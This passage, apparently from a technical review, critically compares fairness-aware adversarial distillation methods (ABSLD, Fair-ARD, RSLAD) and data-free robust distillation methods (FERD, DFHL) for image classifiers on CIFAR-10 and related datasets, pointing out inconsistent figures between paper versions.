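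|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.25 / 25.5 |
| Fair-RSLAD | 51.23 / 25.1 | 50.69 / 25.4 |
| Fair-IAD | 49.28 / 25.6 | 49.58 / 25.0 |
| Fair-MTARD | 50.60 / 22.6 | 50.36 / 22.3 |
| Fair-ARD | 49.13 / 29.2 | 47.97 / 25.1 |

Three of the four Fair versions agree to within 0.6 points on both measures, but Fair-ARD falls short by 4.1 points on the weakest class. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because worst-class accuracy varied by only about 1.2 points between the TRADES runs in the DAFA paper, and Yue and colleagues averaged five runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that their way of choosing checkpoints may cause slight differences from published results, but it favors checkpoints that do well on the weakest class, so it should have raised the figure.

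With MobileNet-V2, Fair-ARD scores 27.6% on the weakest class in the rerun, 3.6 points more than Yue and colleagues reported, so the evidence does not suggest that the rerun treated Fair-ARD unfairly. A difference in training settings seems the most likely cause of the gap.

The RSLAD rows give a more serious reason to doubt class weights. Yue and colleagues found that adding weights to RSLAD improved the weakest class by 4.2 points, while Zhao and colleagues found no gain. The weighted students score about the same in both papers, but plain RSLAD scores 4.6 points higher in Zhao and colleagues' later paper. If the checkpoint rule caused that improvement, then choosing a better checkpoint helped RSLAD about as much as class weights did, and combining the two gave no further gain. This doubt doesn't apply to ABSLD, which starts from the same RSLAD settings under the same rule and still gains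 5.5 points.

Several entries in the later paper can't be right. AutoAttack should leave a network with lower accuracy than the C&W attack, which takes only 30 steps here. Yet BAT, another method that reweights classes, has higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than under C&W with both networks (48.18% against 47.49%, and 42.65% against 41.85%). CFA's average with MobileNet-V2 is 2.1 points higher under AutoAttack (50.68% against 48.62%). A tiny excess is possible because C&W is not one of AutoAttack's four components, but 2 points is not credible. CFA's AutoAttack results for this network are also nearly identical to RSLAD's on all three measures, which suggests that someone tested the wrong network or copied the wrong results.

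The PGD results for Fair-ARD also look like a copying error. Average accuracy is 50.91% and worst-class accuracy is 29.90% for both ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, although their NSDs differ. Two different networks would hardly ever match on both accuracies.

Other figures changed between the two ABSLD papers. With hand-set temperatures, worst-class accuracy under C&W changed from 25.4% to 29.8%, while the average and the NSD stayed the same. The NSDs on Tiny-ImageNet roughly doubled, although the accuracies stayed the same. The later NSDs are probably correct. For RSLAD on clean images, the later NSD of 0.388 implies a standard deviation of 18.6 points around a mean of 47.95%. If class accuracies were normally distributed, the weakest tenth of classes would average about 15%, close to the reported 15.6%. With the earlier NSD, they would average about 32%.

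None of these errors affects the AutoAttack comparison between ABSLD and RSLAD on CIFAR-10, but Zhao and colleagues trained each network only once because of the computing time. They partly make up for this by testing other settings. They trained ABSLD's ResNet-18 with seven combinations of four starting temperatures and four values of η, and the weakest class always reached between 29.8% and 31.0%. That is at least 4.3 points above RSLAD's 25.5%, so a lucky run can't explain the gain. However, all seven results come from the same group and the same code, and an independent replication would be more useful than testing further settings.

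### Sharper labels on images that the student cannot learn

ABSLD gives its most confident labels to the classes on which the student does worst. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that confident labels do harm on "unlearnable" images, whose robust features a small student can't represent. The student memorizes noise in these images instead, which makes it less robust on new images. Unlearnable images are probably most common in the hard classes, so ABSLD should make this problem worse in the classes it is meant to help. This is an inference from combining the two lines of work, and the results for ABSLD don't show the expected damage.

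Both could be right, since the theory is about individual images, while ABSLD changes the labels of a whole class. Most cat images may be learnable, and sharper labels may help the student on those more than they hurt it on the rest.

A low temperature also adds little confidence where the teacher has almost none. In the theory, a good teacher has a logit of zero on unlearnable images, which stays zero when divided by any temperature. In a choice between two classes, a temperature of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.55 only to 0.60 but raises 0.80 to 0.94. If a teacher is undecided about the unlearnable cats and fairly sure of the others, ABSLD mostly sharpens the labels that the student can use. The same temperatures could do harm if the teacher is confident about everything.

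The damage might also come too late in training for the published results to show it. The theory predicts that memorization starts after the student has learned what it can, and Zhao and colleagues report the best checkpoint rather than the last. They did measure the gap between the risk on training and test images after 200 and 300 epochs, and it was smaller with class temperatures than with class weights in every class. This is only weak evidence against the conflict. Class weights also make the student concentrate on hard images, so a comparison with plain RSLAD would be more useful, and softer labels for the easy classes themselves change the measured risk.

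A direct test would apply the low temperatures only to images that the student can learn and leave the teacher's labels on the unlearnable images unchanged. If the weakest class then became more robust than with ABSLD, and stayed so until the last epoch, confident labels on unlearnable images would be part of what limits its robustness under ABSLD.

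## Distillation without the original training data

Data-free distillation trains the student on synthetic images made with the teacher's help. It is used when only the trained teacher is available, because the original training set is too large to store or too private to share. *Out of Thin Air* (2024) argues that the settings that most need robustness usually involve private data.

Students distilled without the original training data are much less robust. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained with FERD, a data-free method designed to improve robustness on weak classes, has about 40% accuracy under AutoAttack and 21% on its weakest class. ABSLD, which trains on real images and adjusts the teacher's labels for each class, reaches 50% and 31%. The first version of the FERD paper made the method look much stronger because its accuracy figures for simpler attacks were far too high.

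### How a teacher helps to make images

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an image. The trainer chooses a label y, such as cat, generates an image x and runs it through the teacher T and the student S. The gradients then show how to change the generator's weights, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. FERD's generator loss includes three terms that are common in this field:

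$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(y, T(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{differ}} = -\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bn}} = \sum_l \Big(\|\mu_l(x)-\mu_l\|_2 + \|\sigma^2_l(x)-\sigma^2_l\|_2\Big)$$

The label loss is low when the teacher classifies the image as a cat. Images can meet this condition without looking like the original data, so the generator also uses statistics stored during the teacher's training. Batch normalization, a standard component of these networks, stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel in a layer l over the training images. If a channel averaged 0.3 on the real images and averages 0.9 on a batch of synthetic ones, the batch-normalization loss pushes the generator to bring the average back toward 0.3.

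The remaining term rewards images on which teacher and student disagree, since the student has little to learn from the others. (The published formula has no minus sign here, but without one the generator would look for images on which the two networks agree.)

When Li and colleagues, who developed FERD, multiplied the weight of the label loss by five, average accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 39.73% to 33.67%, and accuracy on the weakest class fell from 16.9% to 11.8%. They explain that too much weight on the labels makes the images less varied.

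Four of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with FERD were designed only for clean accuracy: ZSKT (2019), DeepInv (2020), CMI (2021) and Fast (2022). To make the students robust, they added PGD perturbations to the synthetic images and trained with the RSLAD loss, which uses the teacher's soft labels on clean and perturbed images. For Fast with a ResNet-18 student, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.95% to 33.24% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.51% to 72.20%.

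The 27.95% is surprisingly high for a student that never trained on a perturbed image. Goldblum and colleagues' students gained much less robustness from WideResNet teachers when trained on real clean images. One possible reason is that a teacher has not memorized synthetic images, so its soft labels for them may contain more information. But the two papers used different teachers and students, and nobody has tested this explanation.

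Two other methods were designed for robustness from the start. DFARD, introduced in *Out of Thin Air*, adapts the generator and the temperature during training. DERD (2024) uses a clean teacher and a robust teacher on the same synthetic images and combines their gradients so that neither dominates.

### DFHL: copying robustness from hard labels

The generator losses above need full access to the teacher. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, 2023) studied a customer who can only send images to a commercial service and get back one class name for each. Their method, DFHL, is meant to show that such a customer could copy a robust model without paying for adversarial training. An earlier method that also treated the teacher as a black box needed 4 billion queries.

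DFHL cannot compute gradients through the teacher, so it trains the generator on the student's gradients instead. The student's gradients are unreliable at first, and a generator fitted too closely to them would produce images that only the student recognizes. To limit this, Yuan and colleagues train the generator for only a few steps at a time, smooth the labels and randomly alter the images. They also add a loss term that encourages each batch to contain all classes in similar numbers.

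The method then moves each synthetic image towards the student's decision boundaries by raising the entropy of its output:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(S(x))\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy H is zero when the student assigns all probability to one class, and it grows as the probability spreads over more classes. The teacher labels the resulting images, and the student trains on these labels, which show which side of the teacher's boundary each image is on.

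An older method instead changed the images, within a perturbation budget, to move the student's output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Yuan and colleagues argue that this concentrates the images in the few places where all classes meet, while raising the entropy spreads them along the boundaries. However, both objectives have the same optimum, so any difference must come from how the images change over a limited number of steps.

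Their tests suggest that the budget matters more than the objective. With a MobileNet-V2 student and real images from another dataset, DFHL's image changes gave 18.98% robust accuracy under PGD. Going back to the older objective lowered this to 18.26%, and restoring the budget lowered it to 15.90%. A budget keeps test images recognizable, but synthetic training images don't need to look natural.

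On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues report a student with 77.86% clean accuracy and 39.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, the latter 8.40 points below its teacher's. Li and colleagues reran DFHL with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher that had 57.30% robust accuracy, and their ResNet-18 student reached 36.39%. The more robust teacher did not produce a more robust student, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

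### Equal numbers of images, unequal robustness

Li and colleagues compared the per-class accuracies of students trained with five data-free methods with those of the teacher. All five methods choose labels uniformly, so each class gets about the same number of synthetic images. The students were still much more robust on some classes than on others, and the classes ranked in a similar order for the students and the teacher.

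This fits the evidence from real images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but adversarial training on it still leaves some classes less robust than others. A generator that produces the same number of images for each class may also produce more useful images for some classes than others, such as convincing cars but poor cats.

Li and colleagues also conclude that data-free distillation greatly widens the gap between classes, but this depends on the measure. Under AutoAttack, the five data-free ResNet-18 students have NSDs between 0.351 and 0.740, compared with 0.304 for Zhao and colleagues' RSLAD student, which trained on real images. The data-free students are less robust on every kind of average, and their much lower means raise their NSDs, because NSD is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their classes are closer together in percentage points, with standard deviations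 of 11 to 13 points compared with 15.6 for the RSLAD student.

### FERD's three changes

FERD changes how many images the generator makes of each class, what the images contain and how the training attack perturbs them.

To set the number of images, the trainer attacks the synthetic images with PGD-20 and measures how far the teacher's output for the correct class stays ahead of its strongest rival:

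$$m = T(x')_y - \max_{j\neq y} T(x')_j$$

A negative margin m means the attack succeeded. The trainer averages −m over each class and applies a softmax to get each class's share of the images. If the average margins are −0.5 for cat, 0.5 for horse and 1.0 for car, cat gets 63% of the images, horse 23% and car 14%. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cat received 31.4% of the images instead of 10%.

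FERD takes its margin from the teacher, whereas ABSLD and Fair-ARD both measure the student. FERD therefore works best when the student is weak on the same classes as the teacher, and its sampling won't correct weaknesses that only the student has.

FERD changes the images so that features an attacker can easily exploit do not favour any one wrong class. A picture of a cat, for example, may contain faint patterns that the teacher associates with dogs, and a small perturbation can strengthen them. To find such features, FERD adds noise to each channel of a late layer in the teacher and learns how much noise each channel can take before the prediction suffers. It treats channels with a low tolerance as non-robust. The teacher then makes a prediction from those channels alone, and an extra loss term trains the generator to produce images for which this prediction is as close as possible to equal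 probabilities for all classes.

The training attack also tries to avoid favouring particular wrong classes. Li and colleagues noticed that attacks on images of one class succeeded far more often towards some classes than towards others. Their attack looks for the perturbed image x′ that maximizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,T(x')\big) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,T(x')\big)$$

where U gives every class the same probability. The first part moves the teacher's output away from its original answer, and the second keeps the new answer from settling on a single class. At γ = 0 this is an ordinary PGD attack on the teacher. Li and colleagues use 0.5 and found that values of 0.7 and above made the attack too weak.

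There are two reasons to doubt this attack. Its objective is close to the older one that Yuan and colleagues criticized, since both pull outputs towards equal probabilities. The attack also uses only the teacher's gradients, so it may miss perturbations that would fool the student.

Li and colleagues support the idea with a proof that the loss under the worst attack is at most C − 1 times the average loss over all target classes, where C is the number of classes. The bound holds for any set of non-negative losses and is loose. If eight targets on CIFAR-10 have a loss of 0.1 and the ninth has a loss of 2, the average is only 0.31, although the student is very vulnerable to attacks toward the ninth target. They also prove that sampling a weak class more often reduces its risk faster in a single training step, as long as the gradients of the other classes don't oppose its gradient too strongly.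 Neither proof shows how robust the student will be after training.

### Which change helps the weakest class

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with parts of FERD removed:

| | Clean, average | Clean, weakest class | Attacked, average | Attacked, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FERD | 79.26 | 65.9 | 42.24 | 20.8 |
| Equal class sampling | 79.53 | 63.2 | 42.54 | 17.2 |
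| No feature suppression | 78.42 | 65.3 | 41.01 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary training attack | 77.57 | 65.1 | 41.24 | 20.0 |
| Neither of the last two | 77.48 | 62.5 | 40.92 | 20.3 |

Class sampling raises the weakest class's accuracy under attack by 3.6 points. The other two changes together raise it by half a point and raise the average by 1.3 points.

The published table labels the attacked columns AutoAttack, but in the main results the full method's 42.24% average accuracy is under PGD, while its 20.8% worst-class accuracy is under AutoAttack, so it is unclear which attack the other rows used. In a similar experiment under PGD in the September 2025 preprint, class sampling also had the largest effect, adding 4.0 points to the weakest class's accuracy.

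Li and colleagues also replaced their margin with the number of attack steps, the measure used by Fair-ARD, and tried four formulas for turning it into weights. Accuracy on the weakest class under PGD was between 17.1% and 18.2%, compared with 20.4% for the margin. Unlike a step count, the margin distinguishes images that narrowly survive every step from those that survive easily, which may explain the difference. However, each figure appears to come from a single student.

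### The headline gains

The preprint's abstract gives a gain of 15.1 points on the weakest class under FGSM. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives 11.3. Both figures are for MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, the most favourable case. The next table shows FERD's lead over the best competing method on the weakest class, in percentage points:

| | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
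| MobileNet-V2, preprint | 15.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| MobileNet-V2, published | 11.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-18, preprint | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, published | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

For MobileNet-V2, a gain of about 6.5 points under AutoAttack appears in both versions and is too large to be sampling error, but it is only a little over half the published headline figure. The best competitor on the weakest class also depends on the attack. It is DERD under FGSM, with 22.1% against DFHL's 16.7%, and DFHL under AutoAttack, with 13.7% against DERD's 12.0%.

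The ResNet-18 gain is much less certain. Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights for the generator's losses, and accuracy on the weakest class under AutoAttack ranged from 11.8% to 20.8%. They adopted the combination with the highest score. DFHL's 18.5% is higher than three of the nine results and equal to a fourth. If they chose the combination using the test images, part of the 2.3-point lead over DFHL comes from picking the best of several tries. With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher instead, the lead shrank to 0.4 points.

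FERD's robustness is also no more even across classes than DFHL's. Under AutoAttack, its standard deviation across classes is slightly higher, at 13.0 points against 12.8 for ResNet-18 and 13.3 against 12.0 for MobileNet-V2. Its NSD is lower with both students (0.325 against 0.351 for ResNet-18) only because its average robustness is higher.

### Why the first PGD figures were too high

In the preprint, FERD's ResNet-18 student had 55.10% accuracy under PGD-20 but 39.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of 15.8 points. Zhao and colleagues' adversarially trained and distilled CIFAR-10 networks, which were trained on real images, dropped by between 1.4 and 4.5 points. A drop as large as FERD's can come from gradient masking in the network or from a PGD test that was too weak.

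The published version makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. The table gives average accuracy for the ResNet-18 students:

| Method | PGD-20, preprint | PGD-20, published | AutoAttack, preprint | AutoAttack, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | 43.06 | 22.88 | 17.16 | 17.16 |
| CMI | 43.07 | 28.94 | 26.87 | 26.85 |
| DeepInv | 42.22 | 27.95 | 25.19 | 25.19 |
| Fast | 54.70 | 39.64 | 33.19 | 33.24 |
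| DFHL | 51.23 | 36.99 | 36.37 | 36.39 |
| FERD | 55.10 | 42.24 | 39.33 | 40.12 |

The five competing students have exactly the same clean accuracy in both versions and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, so they are almost certainly the same networks. Yet their accuracy under PGD fell by 14 to 20 points. Gradient masking is a property of a network and would still be present in a repeated test, so Li and colleagues must have run PGD differently.

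The most likely cause is a smaller perturbation budget in the preprint. Too few PGD steps would not explain why the FGSM figures for the same networks also fell by 12 to 15 points in the published version, because FGSM takes only one step. Across the competing students of both architectures, the accuracy drop under FGSM in the preprint was only 50% to 64% of the drop in the published version. A budget of about half the usual size, such as 4/255, would have roughly this effect. Neither version's description of its experiments states the test budget, so this is an inference.

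Li and colleagues also changed FERD's distillation loss in the published version, so its student is a new network. The student's drop from PGD to AutoAttack is now 2.1 points for ResNet-18 and 3.6 for MobileNet-V2, both within the normal range. Fast and ZSKT still show drops of 5 to 6 points, slightly more than usual.

FERD's results also have some smaller inconsistencies. Its ResNet-18 student has 20.8% accuracy on its weakest class under AutoAttack but 19.3% under C&W, which should be the weaker attack. The student's worst-class accuracy under PGD is 20.4% in the main results and 23.5% in a later table. Errors of this size don't affect the MobileNet-V2 gain, but they are as large as the whole ResNet-18 gain.

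### Comparison with students trained on real images

The inflated figures also changed how FERD compared with methods that use real data. Here is the accuracy of MobileNet-V2 students on their weakest CIFAR-10 class:

| | FGSM | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERD, preprint | 50.8 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| FERD, published | 33.4 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| ABSLD, real images | 41.4 | 35.7 | 30.3 |

In the preprint's figures, FERD was 9.4 points ahead of ABSLD under FGSM but 10.2 points behind under AutoAttack. A reader who saw only the FGSM results would have concluded that synthetic images protect the weakest class better than real ones. In the published figures, ABSLD leads under every attack.

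The two papers use different protocols. Zhao and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255. Li and colleagues' AutoAttack results probably use the same budget, since 57.30% is a typical result at 8/255 for a teacher of that architecture. The teachers also differ, with FERD's about 4 points more robust. Zhao and colleagues' checkpoint rule also favours ABSLD. It may have added more than 4 points to RSLAD's weakest class, but it probably doesn't explain all of a 10-point difference.

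A fairer way to estimate the cost of missing data is to compare students trained with the same loss. Li and colleagues' version of Fast uses the RSLAD loss on synthetic images, and Zhao and colleagues trained RSLAD itself on real ones. The results are for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack:

| Method | Images | Average | Weakest class | Weakest class as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | real | 51.25 | 25.5 | 50% |
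| Fast with RSLAD loss | synthetic | 33.24 | 17.7 | 53% |
| FERD | synthetic | 40.12 | 20.8 | 52% |
| ABSLD | real | 50.25 | 31.0 | 62% |

With the same training loss, the student trained on synthetic images is 18 points less robust on average and 8 points less robust on its weakest class. FERD recovers more than a third of both drops. But its accuracy on the weakest class is still only about half its average accuracy, as with RSLAD, which does nothing to protect weak classes. Of the four, only ABSLD has a clearly better ratio. FERD therefore helps this student mainly by making better training images for all classes.

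These differences reflect the teacher, the training length and the checkpoint rule as well as the images. Separating these effects would require training the same student with the same teacher and loss, once on real images and once on synthetic ones. Combining FERD's class sampling with ABSLD's temperatures would also show whether their benefits for weak classes add up.

On datasets with more classes, data-free students have almost no robustness on their weakest classes. On CIFAR-100, FERD's ResNet-18 has 1.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of classes, the same as Fast, while ABSLD, which trains on real images, has 5.6%. The preprint had reported 4.4% for FERD. On Tiny-ImageNet, every data-free method that Li and colleagues tested, including FERD, has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack on the weakest tenth of classes.
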